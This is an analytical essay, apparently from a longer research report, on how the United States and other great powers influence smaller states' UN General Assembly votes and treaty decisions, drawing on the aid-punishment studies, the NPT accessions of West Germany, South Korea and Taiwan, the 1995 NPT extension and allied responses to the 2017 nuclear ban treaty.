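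Carter and Stone worked backwards, first estimating how likely the United States was to cut aid to a given type of country after a hostile vote, or to raise it after a friendly one. They then used these probabilities to explain the votes. In the first step, they were in effect trying to measure p, the chance of punishment in the decision rule, assuming that governments could judge it from how the United States had treated similar countries.

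Carter and Stone wanted to explain why democracies supported the American position on 41 per cent of important votes and other states on only 29 per cent. The United States was more likely to punish and reward democracies, so shared values may not be the only reason. After a vote against a resolution that the United States supported, the estimated chance of an aid cut was 16 per cent for a democracy and 6 per cent for a strongly autocratic state. Carter and Stone suggest that autocracies usually receive American aid because they are strategically useful, for example as hosts of military bases, which makes it harder to cut them off.

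Most of these resolutions were popular, and a state that opposed one stood out. When the United States voted yes, democracies did too an estimated 99 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for strong autocracies. When the United States voted no, it was usually in a small minority, and too many countries had defied it for punishment to be practical. Democracies supported it in only 10 per cent of those votes, compared with 7 per cent for strong autocracies and 12.5 per cent for mixed regimes. If democracies shared American views, they should have supported it more often than mixed regimes did on these votes too. Carter and Stone conclude that democracies in the developing world were more opposed to American positions than autocracies were, but complied because they expected consequences if they did not.

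The evidence is stronger for the claim about compliance than for the claim about opposition. The estimate for opposition is in the direction Carter and Stone describe but is not statistically significant. However, their model predicts democracies' votes significantly better than a version in which governments ignore the American response.

Another problem is that a good part of the punishments Carter and Stone found may be ordinary fluctuation in aid. Because aid payments change for many reasons, they forecast each country's aid and counted a payment as a punishment only if it fell below the range that should contain 95 per cent of cases. By this measure, 4.6 per cent of votes against the United States led to punishment and 7 per cent of votes with it led to a reward. But about 2.5 per cent of cases would fall below such a range, and 2.5 per cent above it, even if nobody were punishing or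 rewarding anyone.

Some aid cuts may be punishments for something other than General Assembly votes. Carter and Stone's main example is Pakistan, which had unusual aid changes in nine of its eleven democratic years, six of them cuts, and in only one of its seven other years. But the United States suspended most aid to Pakistan in 1990, early in the democratic period, because of its nuclear programme. Cuts of that kind would have happened however Pakistan voted.

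Chiou and colleagues raise a more general version of this objection. Carter and Stone assume that, after accounting for factors such as income and trade, nothing else affects both the vote and the aid, but a new government could easily affect both. When Chiou and colleagues allowed for such hidden causes, democracies no longer seemed clearly more vulnerable to American punishment. They call their paper incomplete and their results preliminary, so their work weakens the original finding but does not overturn it.

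### Did alliances protect governments from punishment?

In Carter and Stone's model, formal allies were less likely than the average recipient to be punished for voting against the United States in the last years of the Cold War, but they later lost this protection. From 1985 to 1989, an average recipient that voted against the United States had a 2.6 per cent chance of punishment, compared with 0.8 per cent for an ally. From 1990 to 2001, the chances were nearly equal, at 6.3 per cent for the average recipient and 6.8 per cent for an ally.

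This fits Snyder's argument that the United States could not easily discipline its allies while it was competing with the Soviet Union for them. But the Cold War sample covers only five years, and other changes besides the decline of communism affected American aid policy around 1990.

When the United States voted no, an otherwise average ally in this sample supported it 9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the average recipient. Shared alliance membership was therefore not enough to produce agreement on unpopular American positions. But the sample contains only countries that received aid, so it leaves out rich allies such as Germany and Japan, which depend on the United States for defence and have no aid to lose. Most of the resolutions also did not threaten the alliance itself. A vote on the American embargo of Cuba does not affect whether the United States can defend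 Japan, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons could. This makes the aid studies a poor guide to what allies do when a treaty affects their protection.

### Estimating a state's position from its votes

The share of votes on which two states agree is easy to calculate, but it can change even if neither state changes its positions. Suppose a country always agrees with the United States about human rights and always disagrees about the Middle East. If the Assembly votes on five resolutions of each kind, the two states agree on 50 per cent of votes. If the next session has two resolutions on human rights and eight on the Middle East, agreement falls to 20 per cent. A researcher might mistake this change in the agenda for a worsening of relations between the two governments.

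Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, deal with this by placing every state on a line. A simple version of their model gives each state a score on each resolution:

score = b × θ + e

Here θ is the state's position on the line, b is how strongly the resolution divides states along that line, and e covers everything else that affects the vote. Each resolution has two cut-off points. A state votes yes if its score is below the first, abstains if it is between them, and votes no if it is above the second. The researchers look for the positions and cut-offs that best fit the recorded votes.

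The method compares one year with another by using resolutions that come back with essentially the same content. If a state abstains on a text one year and votes yes on the same text the next, the method treats the new vote as evidence that the state has moved. If the Assembly adds a batch of more extreme resolutions, the cut-offs for those resolutions account for the change, and the states' positions can stay where they were. Dreher and colleagues handled agenda changes more roughly, by removing each year's average change in agreement across all countries. That works if a new agenda affects every country equally, but not if it makes some look closer to the United States and others further away.

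A position on the line still describes how a government votes, which may differ from what it wants. If aid buys a state's votes on several resolutions, the method will place the state closer to the donor. A researcher who uses this position to control for the state's preferences will remove part of the influence the study was meant to find. For this reason, Carter and Stone warn against treating UN votes as a simple record of preferences.

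Absences are also hard to interpret. According to Heraty and Kilby, Morse and Coggins found that when the United States and Russia or China took opposite sides on a vote, weaker states were more likely to miss it while attending others the same day. An absence can be useful because each great power may assume that the missing delegate would have supported it. Carter and Stone exclude absences, while Dreher and colleagues count them as disagreement unless the United States was absent too. Neither method identifies governments that are trying to avoid offending anyone. But many absences have no political motive, since small missions do not have enough staff to follow everything.

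Small states also change their votes for reasons other than aid. According to *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, changes in voting are associated with limited capacity as well as dependence on aid. A poor country may ignore a recurring resolution at first and take a position later, once its diplomats have had time to consider it. In voting data, this looks like a change of position, even though aid didn't cause it.

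### A public threat: the Jerusalem vote of December 2017

The United States seldom makes threats over General Assembly votes as openly as it did in December 2017. President Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital on 6 December. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution rejecting changes to the city's status on 18 December, and its supporters took a similar text to the General Assembly. The day before the Assembly voted, Trump complained about countries that take American money and vote against the United States. "Let them vote against us," he said. "We'll save a lot." His ambassador, Nikki Haley, told other governments that the president would be watching.

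On 21 December the Assembly adopted the resolution by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 states absent. Guatemala, Honduras, Togo, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru and Palau joined the United States and Israel in voting against it. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Pakistan, all major recipients of American aid, voted yes. So did Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Australia, Canada, Hungary, Poland and Romania abstained.

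The threat's effect is the difference between this result, which looks like a plain failure, and how states would have voted without the threat. Three weeks earlier, the Assembly had passed its regular resolution on Jerusalem by 151 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions, so support was 23 votes lower in December. The threat may have moved some of those states from yes to an abstention or an absence. But the regular resolution repeated familiar principles, while the December one was an obvious rebuke to the United States. A friendly government might have been reluctant to support that even without a threat to its aid.

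The United States did not make a general aid cut to countries that voted yes on the Jerusalem resolution. In January 2018 it suspended security aid to Pakistan, but said it did so because Pakistan had not acted against militant groups. In July it released 195 million dollars in military aid to Egypt, which had drafted the resolution that the United States vetoed in the Security Council. In 2019 the Trump administration cut aid to Guatemala and Honduras in a dispute over migration, although both had voted with the United States on Jerusalem.

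The decision rule would predict this result for a threat against so many states at once. Some of them stood to lose a lot, but they had good reason to think the United States was unlikely to follow through. It could hardly cut off 128 countries, and it wanted other things from Egypt and Jordan. This fits Carter and Stone's finding that punishment was less common when the United States was isolated. A private threat to a few governments might have been more credible.

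### From votes to ratifications

Influence on ratification is harder to measure, because a state normally ratifies a treaty only once and may take years to do it. Researchers therefore often study both whether and how soon states join.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, is an unusually good comparison. It covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, and lets countries refuse imports when the scientific evidence about their risks is uncertain. The European Union supported it, but the United States, a major exporter of genetically modified crops, opposed important parts of it and did not join. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (Schneider and Urpelainen, 2013) uses this disagreement to study how powerful states affect whether other countries ratify treaties.

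When all the great powers support a treaty, a state with close ties to them may join early simply because it is rich, well administered or keen on treaties in general. The Cartagena Protocol allows a better test because the European Union supported it and the United States did not. If influence matters, ties to the European Union should bring a state in sooner and ties to the United States should keep it out for longer, whereas the other explanations predict no such difference. But this pattern could also arise without pressure from either power. A country that sells food to Europe may ratify because its farmers need to meet European rules, and a country that grows the same modified crops as the United States may have its own reasons to stay out.

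Yonatan Lupu estimated which treaties a state is inclined to join by applying the spatial method to treaty membership, placing states on a map according to the agreements they had already accepted. If a state stays out of a treaty that most of its neighbours on the map have joined, outside pressure is one possible explanation. But the map cannot be used to identify pressure that has shaped a state's decisions for decades, because that pressure would already have affected the state's position.

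### Which comparisons separate influence from alignment?

The most convincing studies use a change that the government did not choose, such as the end of a Security Council term, which falls on a fixed date. Kuziemko and Werker's study uses this change, so it gives the clearest evidence that the United States adjusts its aid to the value of a country's vote, though it cannot show that countries changed how they voted.

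A change of leader provides a better test of whether votes follow aid. Heraty and Kilby summarise a 2013 study by Dreher and Jensen, which found that countries often moved closer to the United States after a new leader took office. The shift was strongest on votes that the State Department had listed as important and much weaker on the rest. This suggests that new leaders wanted to restore good relations and recover lost aid, because leaders who just liked the United States better would probably have moved on both kinds of vote. The comparison is still imperfect, because the important votes may concern subjects on which new leaders tend to differ from their predecessors.

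Great-power influence on treaty participation is easier to detect when great powers disagree, because general enthusiasm for joining cannot fully explain which states join. It is also easier to detect when a great power makes the same request of many states, as the United States did over the International Criminal Court. Kelley studied which states refused that request.

The American aid cuts of 2025 could provide a new test of whether aid buys votes. The Trump administration cancelled most US Agency for International Development programmes within weeks, and many recipients lost money for reasons unrelated to how they had voted at the UN. If aid had been buying votes, the countries that lost the most should have moved further from the American position than those that lost little.

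Such a study would have to avoid raw agreement scores, because the United States changed some of its own positions that year. In February 2025, for example, it voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution on the war in Ukraine that most European states supported. A recipient could have become less aligned with the United States without changing its own vote. Comparing how recipients voted on the same texts before and after the cuts would avoid this problem. Even then, a country that lost its aid might have kept voting with the United States in the hope of getting it back, so the researcher could see no change in its vote even though money was still influencing it.

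## How were reluctant allies brought into the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, is the main case in which rival great powers pressed other states to join the same agreement. Because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted states to join, researchers cannot detect their influence by comparing states friendly to one with states friendly to the other, as they can for the Cartagena Protocol. The best evidence comes from archived government records of what officials told each other in private.

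### The bargain of 1968

The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. France and China did not join until 1992. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear material. In return, the members without nuclear weapons keep the right to nuclear energy and can expect help with it, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

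For a state with no plans to build a bomb, a large part of the attraction was that its neighbours would give up the option too. Suppose a state would gain 4 if it and a neighbour both renounced nuclear weapons, but would lose 10 if it renounced them and the neighbour then built them. If it stays out, it gains and loses nothing. With q as the chance that the neighbour builds weapons, joining is better if

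4 × (1 − q) − 10 × q > 0

This holds if q is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent. A great power that stops a few determined states from building weapons lowers q for all their neighbours, which may then join without pressure.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states into complying with the NPT, and that they could manage this only because most states complied willingly.

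West Germany was the state the Soviet Union most wanted to keep from getting nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said privately that "the treaty is directed against the FRG [West Germany]". He thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a third world war. The historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes him in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017).

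An American plan for a Multilateral Force was an obstacle to a treaty. Under the plan, NATO members would have jointly crewed a nuclear-armed fleet, giving West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without weapons of its own. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the plan as anathema to the Soviet Union, which feared anything that brought West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. Most NATO members also disliked it. By the end, West Germany was its only supporter, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018), a study of American alliances that draws on diplomatic records.

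China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the United States more willing to give up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet. A committee that President Johnson set up after the test advised him to make non-proliferation a top priority and to seek Soviet participation. The Soviet Union then softened its objections to other forms of nuclear cooperation within NATO, and the United States dropped the fleet. The two governments had agreed on the core of their bargain before most of the states it would bind had any say.

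### West Germany's objections and the changes it won

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer considered the promise binding only while circumstances stayed the same, and they soon seemed to be changing. In 1955, a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. The next summer, the *New York Times* reported a plan to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote to the US secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and he later joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Lanoszka concludes that fear of American troop withdrawals drove Adenauer's interest in these weapons.

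By the time the superpowers drafted the NPT, West German leaders had decided against an independent nuclear force, but they still had several objections to the treaty. The country had one of the most advanced civilian nuclear industries in the world, and officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would learn its secrets. Diplomats expected more Western troops to leave the country and feared nuclear blackmail after they left. Kurt Kiesinger, chancellor from 1966, complained that the drafts were inflexible, and his foreign minister, Willy Brandt, asked for changes to the rules on duration, withdrawal and amendment. Conservative politicians also resented the treaty's two classes of member. They called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension", after the peace treaty of 1919. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, threatened to resign and bring down the coalition if West Germany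 accepted it.

The superpowers met some of these objections:

- Inspectors from EURATOM, the European Community's own nuclear agency, could carry out the IAEA's controls in West Germany.
- The treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely.
- The United States stated, on its own behalf, that a future federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

NATO also created a Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, where West Germany could discuss nuclear strategy but not decide on the use of weapons. This gave West Germany much less than the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear fleet, would have. Lanoszka calls the outcome a defeat for West Germany, though it gave the government something to show for giving up the fleet.

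### Did American threats make West Germany sign?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance alone is not enough, because an ally in a dangerous position can never be sure its protection will last and will want its own nuclear weapons as insurance. In his theory, the protector must therefore threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb and promise to keep defending it if it does not. The threat should work when the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the evidence convincing. He cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which is hard to explain if protection removes the desire for them.

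According to Lanoszka, the argument depends on a meeting in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Kiesinger. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and face "a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed", presumably by the Soviet Union. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) emphasises how vulnerable West Germany was to a preventive Soviet attack, meaning one launched before West Germany became too strong. Rostow was therefore partly threatening West Germany and partly describing a danger that existed whatever the United States did.

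Lanoszka doubts that Rostow's warning had much effect. West Germany had already decided against its own nuclear force, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Barzel did not mention the threat in his written summary of the meeting for Kiesinger. Other historians have found that the Johnson administration chose patience and persuasion over harsh pressure. Gerzhoy notes that Kiesinger moved during 1967 from public hostility to private assurances that he would not obstruct the treaty. That change came before Rostow's warning, so the warning could not have caused it, though earlier pressure might have. Lanoszka thinks the hostility may have been a bargaining tactic.

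Lanoszka also objects that if an ally wants the bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it makes the bomb more attractive. Gerzhoy answers that the threat comes with a promise of protection, but Miller notes that Gerzhoy does not specify how many troops or how much consultation would make the promise convincing.

The United States had already threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany over money. In the 1960s it wanted West Germany to buy enough American weapons to offset the cost of keeping American forces there, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, linked the troops to these payments. West Germany still paid only 267 million of a promised 1.14 billion dollars in the first year of the 1964 agreement. This suggests that West German leaders doubted the United States would leave, since a withdrawal would also have damaged American defenses against the Soviet Union.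 It does not refute Gerzhoy, because a government can resist paying and still give way on a treaty.

An election led West Germany to sign the NPT. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed on 28 November. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and the Soviet bloc saw signing as one test of his sincerity. He could therefore expect a benefit from Moscow that his conservative predecessors had valued less. The Nixon administration mostly stayed out of the matter, and according to one document from the time, this "absence of pressure" reduced emotional resistance in Germany.

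American protection still limited what West Germany could do. Kiesinger admitted in 1966 that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and in 1969 that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". Egon Bahr, Brandt's main adviser, warned in 1968 that refusing would strain relations with the United States and leave West Germany isolated. The alliance seems to have ruled out a permanent refusal, while domestic politics and Ostpolitik decided when West Germany signed. It ratified the treaty in 1975, after EURATOM and the IAEA had settled the details of inspection.

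### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The three East Asian allies show that ratification is a poor measure of restraint. Taiwan continued its weapons work after becoming the first of the three to join, while Japan, the last to join, built no weapons.

| Ally | Signed | Ratified | What the United States threatened to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | Its protection, in a private warning of 1968 |
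| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | No specific threat clearly established |
| South Korea | July 1968 | April 1975 | Reactor finance and technology and, in general terms, the security partnership |
| Taiwan | July 1968 | January 1970 | Nuclear cooperation, including reactor fuel, after it had joined |

Japan shared some of West Germany's objections. It wanted inspections no stricter than those in the EURATOM countries, and some conservatives did not want to permanently give up the option of building nuclear weapons. According to Lanoszka, the Ford administration could have pressed Japan harder but chose not to for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Japan still ratified the treaty, perhaps because it wanted the treaty on the terms it finally obtained, or because it guessed that refusing would eventually hurt its alliance with the United States.

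The United States treated South Korea more harshly. Lanoszka describes an American campaign from 1974 to 1976 that "strong-armed" the government into ratifying the treaty and seemed to end its weapons programme. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also insisted on ratification. The best-documented American threat came later in 1975, over South Korea's plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The American ambassador asked whether South Korea was prepared to risk American reactor technology and finance, and the two countries' wider political and security partnership, for the plant. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

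This pressure did not settle the matter. President Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That year, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the ambassador that the United States give his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan, although South Korea already had one. South Korea continued to violate inspection rules into the early 1980s.

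Taiwan had begun preparing for a weapons programme before it ratified the NPT. In the 1970s it ran a Canadian-supplied research reactor that could produce plutonium, and worked on ways to extract it. In 1976 and 1977 the United States warned that it would end nuclear cooperation, which Taiwan relied on to fuel its power stations. Taiwan promised to stop but later resumed some of the work. In 1988 a senior scientist who had been passing information to the CIA left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

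The treaty still helped the United States in Taiwan, because it gave inspectors grounds to investigate and American officials a promise to cite. But the threat to cut off nuclear fuel affected Taiwan's weapons work more than ratification did.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

Historians and political scientists offer three main explanations of why so many states joined the NPT, and the states that refused are a good test of them. Coe and Vaynman emphasise joint enforcement by the superpowers. They argue that it arose because the superpowers' early nuclear-armed allies proved harder to control, and they support their account with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, emphasises a long-standing American policy of using treaties, guarantees, sanctions and even military action to slow, halt and reverse the spread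 of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies. The third explanation is that states joined because the treaty served their own security interests.

India's case does not fit well with the theory that the superpowers colluded. In 1967 and 1968 its criticism of the treaty irritated the Soviet Union, largely because it might encourage West Germany to refuse to join as well. When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. By then West Germany had committed itself to the treaty, and a nuclear India could help to balance China. Nuti infers from cases like this that Moscow was more concerned about Germany than about proliferation in general. He thinks the superpowers worked together mainly because each could now destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe.

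The United States tried and failed to stop the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear weapons programmes, then put other priorities first. In 1969 President Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce nuclear weapons, and the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign the treaty. The United States sought a similar arrangement with Pakistan, whose help it needed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said the United States still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

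Gavin's theory can accommodate these deals because it includes efforts to limit the damage once a state has the bomb. The political scientist Julia Macdonald, who also contributed to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, sees a problem with this breadth. If troop deployments, reactor sales and nuclear sharing can all count as ways of holding back the bomb, it is hard to say which policies would not. The theory explains why the United States kept trying to hold back the bomb, but is less useful for predicting when it would impose a serious penalty.

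The holdouts' security interests explain their refusal better. India had fought a war with China in 1962, Pakistan faced a much larger India, and Israel faced several hostile neighbours. None had the kind of American troop presence and nuclear guarantee that West Germany, Japan and South Korea had. Pakistan belonged to American-backed alliances for a time, but these did not commit the United States to fight India. But security interests do not explain everything. South Korea and Taiwan also faced dangerous neighbours and wanted a nuclear option, yet they gave in when the United States threatened to withhold things they needed. So self-interest probably explains most of the membership, and coercion a few important cases.

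### The extension of 1995

Because West Germany and others had won a 25-year limit on the treaty, its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all members. The United States wanted an indefinite extension, but Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* reports that most members opposed one beforehand and that experts expected a limited extension.

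On 11 May 1995, the treaty's members made it permanent without a vote. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counts 174 of 179 members as taking part. The members could not agree on how to vote, including whether the ballot should be secret. An open ballot would have let the United States see who had opposed it. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, avoided the problem by asking members to agree that a majority for indefinite extension existed. A government that disliked the result could accept that the majority existed without voting for the extension.

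A participant recalls in InDepthNews' *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that he kept a briefcase under his seat with declarations of support for indefinite extension, signed by the heads of 111 delegations. About 90 would have been enough to win a vote. The signatures don't show why each government supported the extension.

Opponents who expected to lose could trade their consent for concessions. Along with the treaty's indefinite extension, the conference adopted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, had proposed the principles. The Acronym Institute estimates that without these decisions as many as a third of the members might have refused to accept the extension. The resolution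 on the Middle East mattered most to the Arab states, which wanted the conference to address Israel's weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* judges that the conference could not have avoided a vote without it. Many states without nuclear weapons also hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, and Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, thinks that without this hope they would have been less willing to support indefinite extension.

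Scholars disagree about how much American power contributed to the outcome. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that the end of the Cold War allowed the United States to entrench a treaty that many states considered unjust, because holdouts could no longer evade pressure by playing one superpower off against the other. Onderco, drawing on interviews with participants and newly declassified documents, replies that the United States could never have coerced all the opponents, and that neither coercion nor persuasion was enough alone. He attributes the result to the network of ties between governments. The two views are partly compatible, since American power helps explain how supporters reached a majority, and the concessions explain why the losing side did not force a vote.

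NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but the promises made to win their support have not been fully kept. The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The members that accepted these promises can no longer threaten to let the NPT expire.

### When pressure worked

Pressure worked best when both superpowers wanted the same state in the treaty. West Germany could not escape American pressure by turning to the Soviet Union, which wanted it to sign even more than the United States did. India had more room to refuse, because the Soviet Union cared much less about an Indian bomb than a West German one. It was also easier for an ally to join if the great powers changed the terms, as they did for West Germany on inspections and the treaty's duration.

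American threats were more credible when carrying them out would have harmed the United States little, as Barrett's point about punishments that harm the punisher would suggest. South Korea and Taiwan had more reason to expect to lose a reactor loan or a fuel supply than West Germany had to expect to lose American protection. South Korea and Taiwan also needed American technology, whereas West Germany's growing economy made it harder to punish.

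The treaty also asked most allies to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, not weapons they already had. Lanoszka concludes that discouraging an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than ending it once it has begun. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which both returned to weapons work, support this conclusion. The United States was still working to stop Taiwan's programme 18 years after Taiwan ratified the treaty.

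## Why did allies stay out of the nuclear ban but join the mine and cluster munition bans?

The United States worked to bring its allies into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has stayed outside three later weapons bans. Most of its allies still joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. No NATO member has joined the third, the 2017 nuclear ban.

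### The request of October 2016 and the votes that followed

In a paper dated 17 October 2016, ten days before the vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States asked allies to oppose nuclear ban talks and stay away from them. It argued that a ban was "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". France's foreign ministry also wrote to French members of the European Parliament asking them to vote against a resolution in favour of the talks, according to ICAN (2016), the campaign that published the American paper.

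ICAN claims that every NATO member except the Netherlands then voted no, and Reif gives the same account of the committee vote on 27 October. But the roll call for the full Assembly vote on 23 December, in the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), shows Albania, Estonia and Italy voting yes, the Netherlands abstaining, and the other 24 NATO members voting no. The resolution passed by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions.

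At least one of these three votes was a mistake. A technical error put Italy among the supporters, and Italy later had it corrected, according to a research note from the Italian Senate. Albania voted no a year later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), so its yes may also have been an error. Estonia's vote is unexplained, but a deliberate switch from no to yes within two months would be odd for a government that relies heavily on NATO. ICAN's claim is therefore right about the committee and probably right about what governments intended in December.

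A defence treaty with the United States did not determine how a state voted. Among states with such treaties, Australia, Japan and South Korea voted no, but the Philippines and Thailand voted yes and later joined the ban. Both already belonged to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, and nuclear weapons play little part in American plans to defend them.

Russia voted no, and one of its officials told the committee that a hasty ban would be "catastrophic". But none of the five other states then in its military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, voted with it in December. Kazakhstan and Tajikistan voted yes, Armenia and Belarus abstained, and Kyrgyzstan did not vote. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons for forty years, ratified the ban in 2019.

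The allies that opposed the talks seem to have objected to a binding prohibition more than to criticism of nuclear weapons. On the day it voted on the talks, the committee also approved a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons by 143 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly*. Since 38 states opposed the talks, at least 22 of them did not vote against the resolution.

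It is hard to tell how much the American paper changed, since many allies had already voted in the UN working group in August against the talks. At most, the paper may have turned some abstentions into votes against. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in March 2013 but later withdrew from the initiative, although it remained frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament, according to the European Leadership Network's *A Balancing Act* (2017).

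### The Netherlands attends and votes no

The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban, even though it is one of five European countries that host American nuclear weapons and its pilots train to deliver them. This suggests that an ally's nuclear role did not decide whether it attended, since Iceland and Norway host no such weapons and stayed away.

Dutch domestic politics explain this better. Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about the TPNW* (2021) names a parliamentary motion of 28 April 2016 as an important reason for the decision to attend. The lower house then pressed the government to support the UN resolution as well, and the government compromised by abstaining. The government's explanation of its vote, *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016), states that it supported a legal prohibition as part of a world without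 nuclear weapons. This allowed the foreign minister to agree with parliament about the goal and with NATO about the timing.

Parliamentary pressure did not have the same effect everywhere. Norway's parliament had also asked its government to work towards a ban, according to *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, but Norway still voted no and stayed away. A parliament can make it politically harder for a government to follow its protector, but the government has to decide whether that pressure outweighs the damage that breaking with the protector would do to the alliance.

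On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The other opponents had boycotted the conference, so the only vote against came from the Netherlands. The Dutch delegation said that the treaty was incompatible with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Netherlands attended the talks despite American influence, and might have stayed out of the treaty even without it. The Dutch government had its own reasons to reject a text that would have required the removal of American weapons from its territory. Attending satisfied parliament and allowed the government to argue for changes. It then voted against the treaty, as the United States would have wished.

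### Sweden votes yes but does not sign

Sweden is better evidence of American influence, because its government had supported the treaty, voting for the talks in 2016 and for the finished text in July 2017. At the time it was a NATO partner, not a member, so it had no American security guarantee to lose. But it was worried about Russia and had been expanding its military cooperation with the United States and NATO.

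In late summer 2017, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that James Mattis, the US defence secretary, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, warning that signing the nuclear ban could harm Sweden's defence cooperation with the United States and NATO. The Swedish government ordered an inquiry, which advised in January 2019 against joining the treaty in its existing form. That July, the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being.

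Mattis's warning came after Sweden voted for the treaty and before it decided not to sign, so it may have changed the outcome. But the government was divided, the centre-right opposition was against signing, and critics had found real weaknesses in the text. Even without the warning, Sweden would have had reason to fear losing NATO's help. *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Hill, 2021) notes that several NATO partners gave their security and their cooperation with the alliance as reasons for staying out.

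Other partners, including Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta, had ratified the treaty by January 2021. Austria and Ireland are democracies in the European Union, like Sweden, and both have long supported disarmament. The main difference is that Sweden lies on the Baltic Sea, close to Russia, and was planning its defence on the assumption that NATO countries would help. This suggests that the warning mattered because Sweden needed the cooperation, and that Sweden's own assessment of its security would also have favoured staying out.

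Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022. The next month, Sweden, Finland, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the first meeting of the nuclear ban's members. Knox (2022), in *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, takes their attendance as a sign that NATO's agreement on nuclear weapons is less complete than it looks. But all six said they would not join the ban, and observers accept no obligations.

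### The letter of October 2020

When the treaty was three ratifications short of the 50 it needed, the United States wrote to the governments that had ratified it and asked them to withdraw. In the letter, it acknowledged their sovereign right to join but told them that "you have made a strategic error", according to *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. It also claimed that the five original nuclear powers and NATO's members were united against the treaty. None of the 47 governments withdrew.

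For most of these governments, the expected loss from ignoring the letter (p × L in the decision rule) was small, because its published passages contain no threat to aid, trade or protection. Most of the ban's members were in Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia or the Pacific, where regional treaties already prohibited nuclear weapons. The ban therefore required few changes from them, and they had no American nuclear protection to lose.

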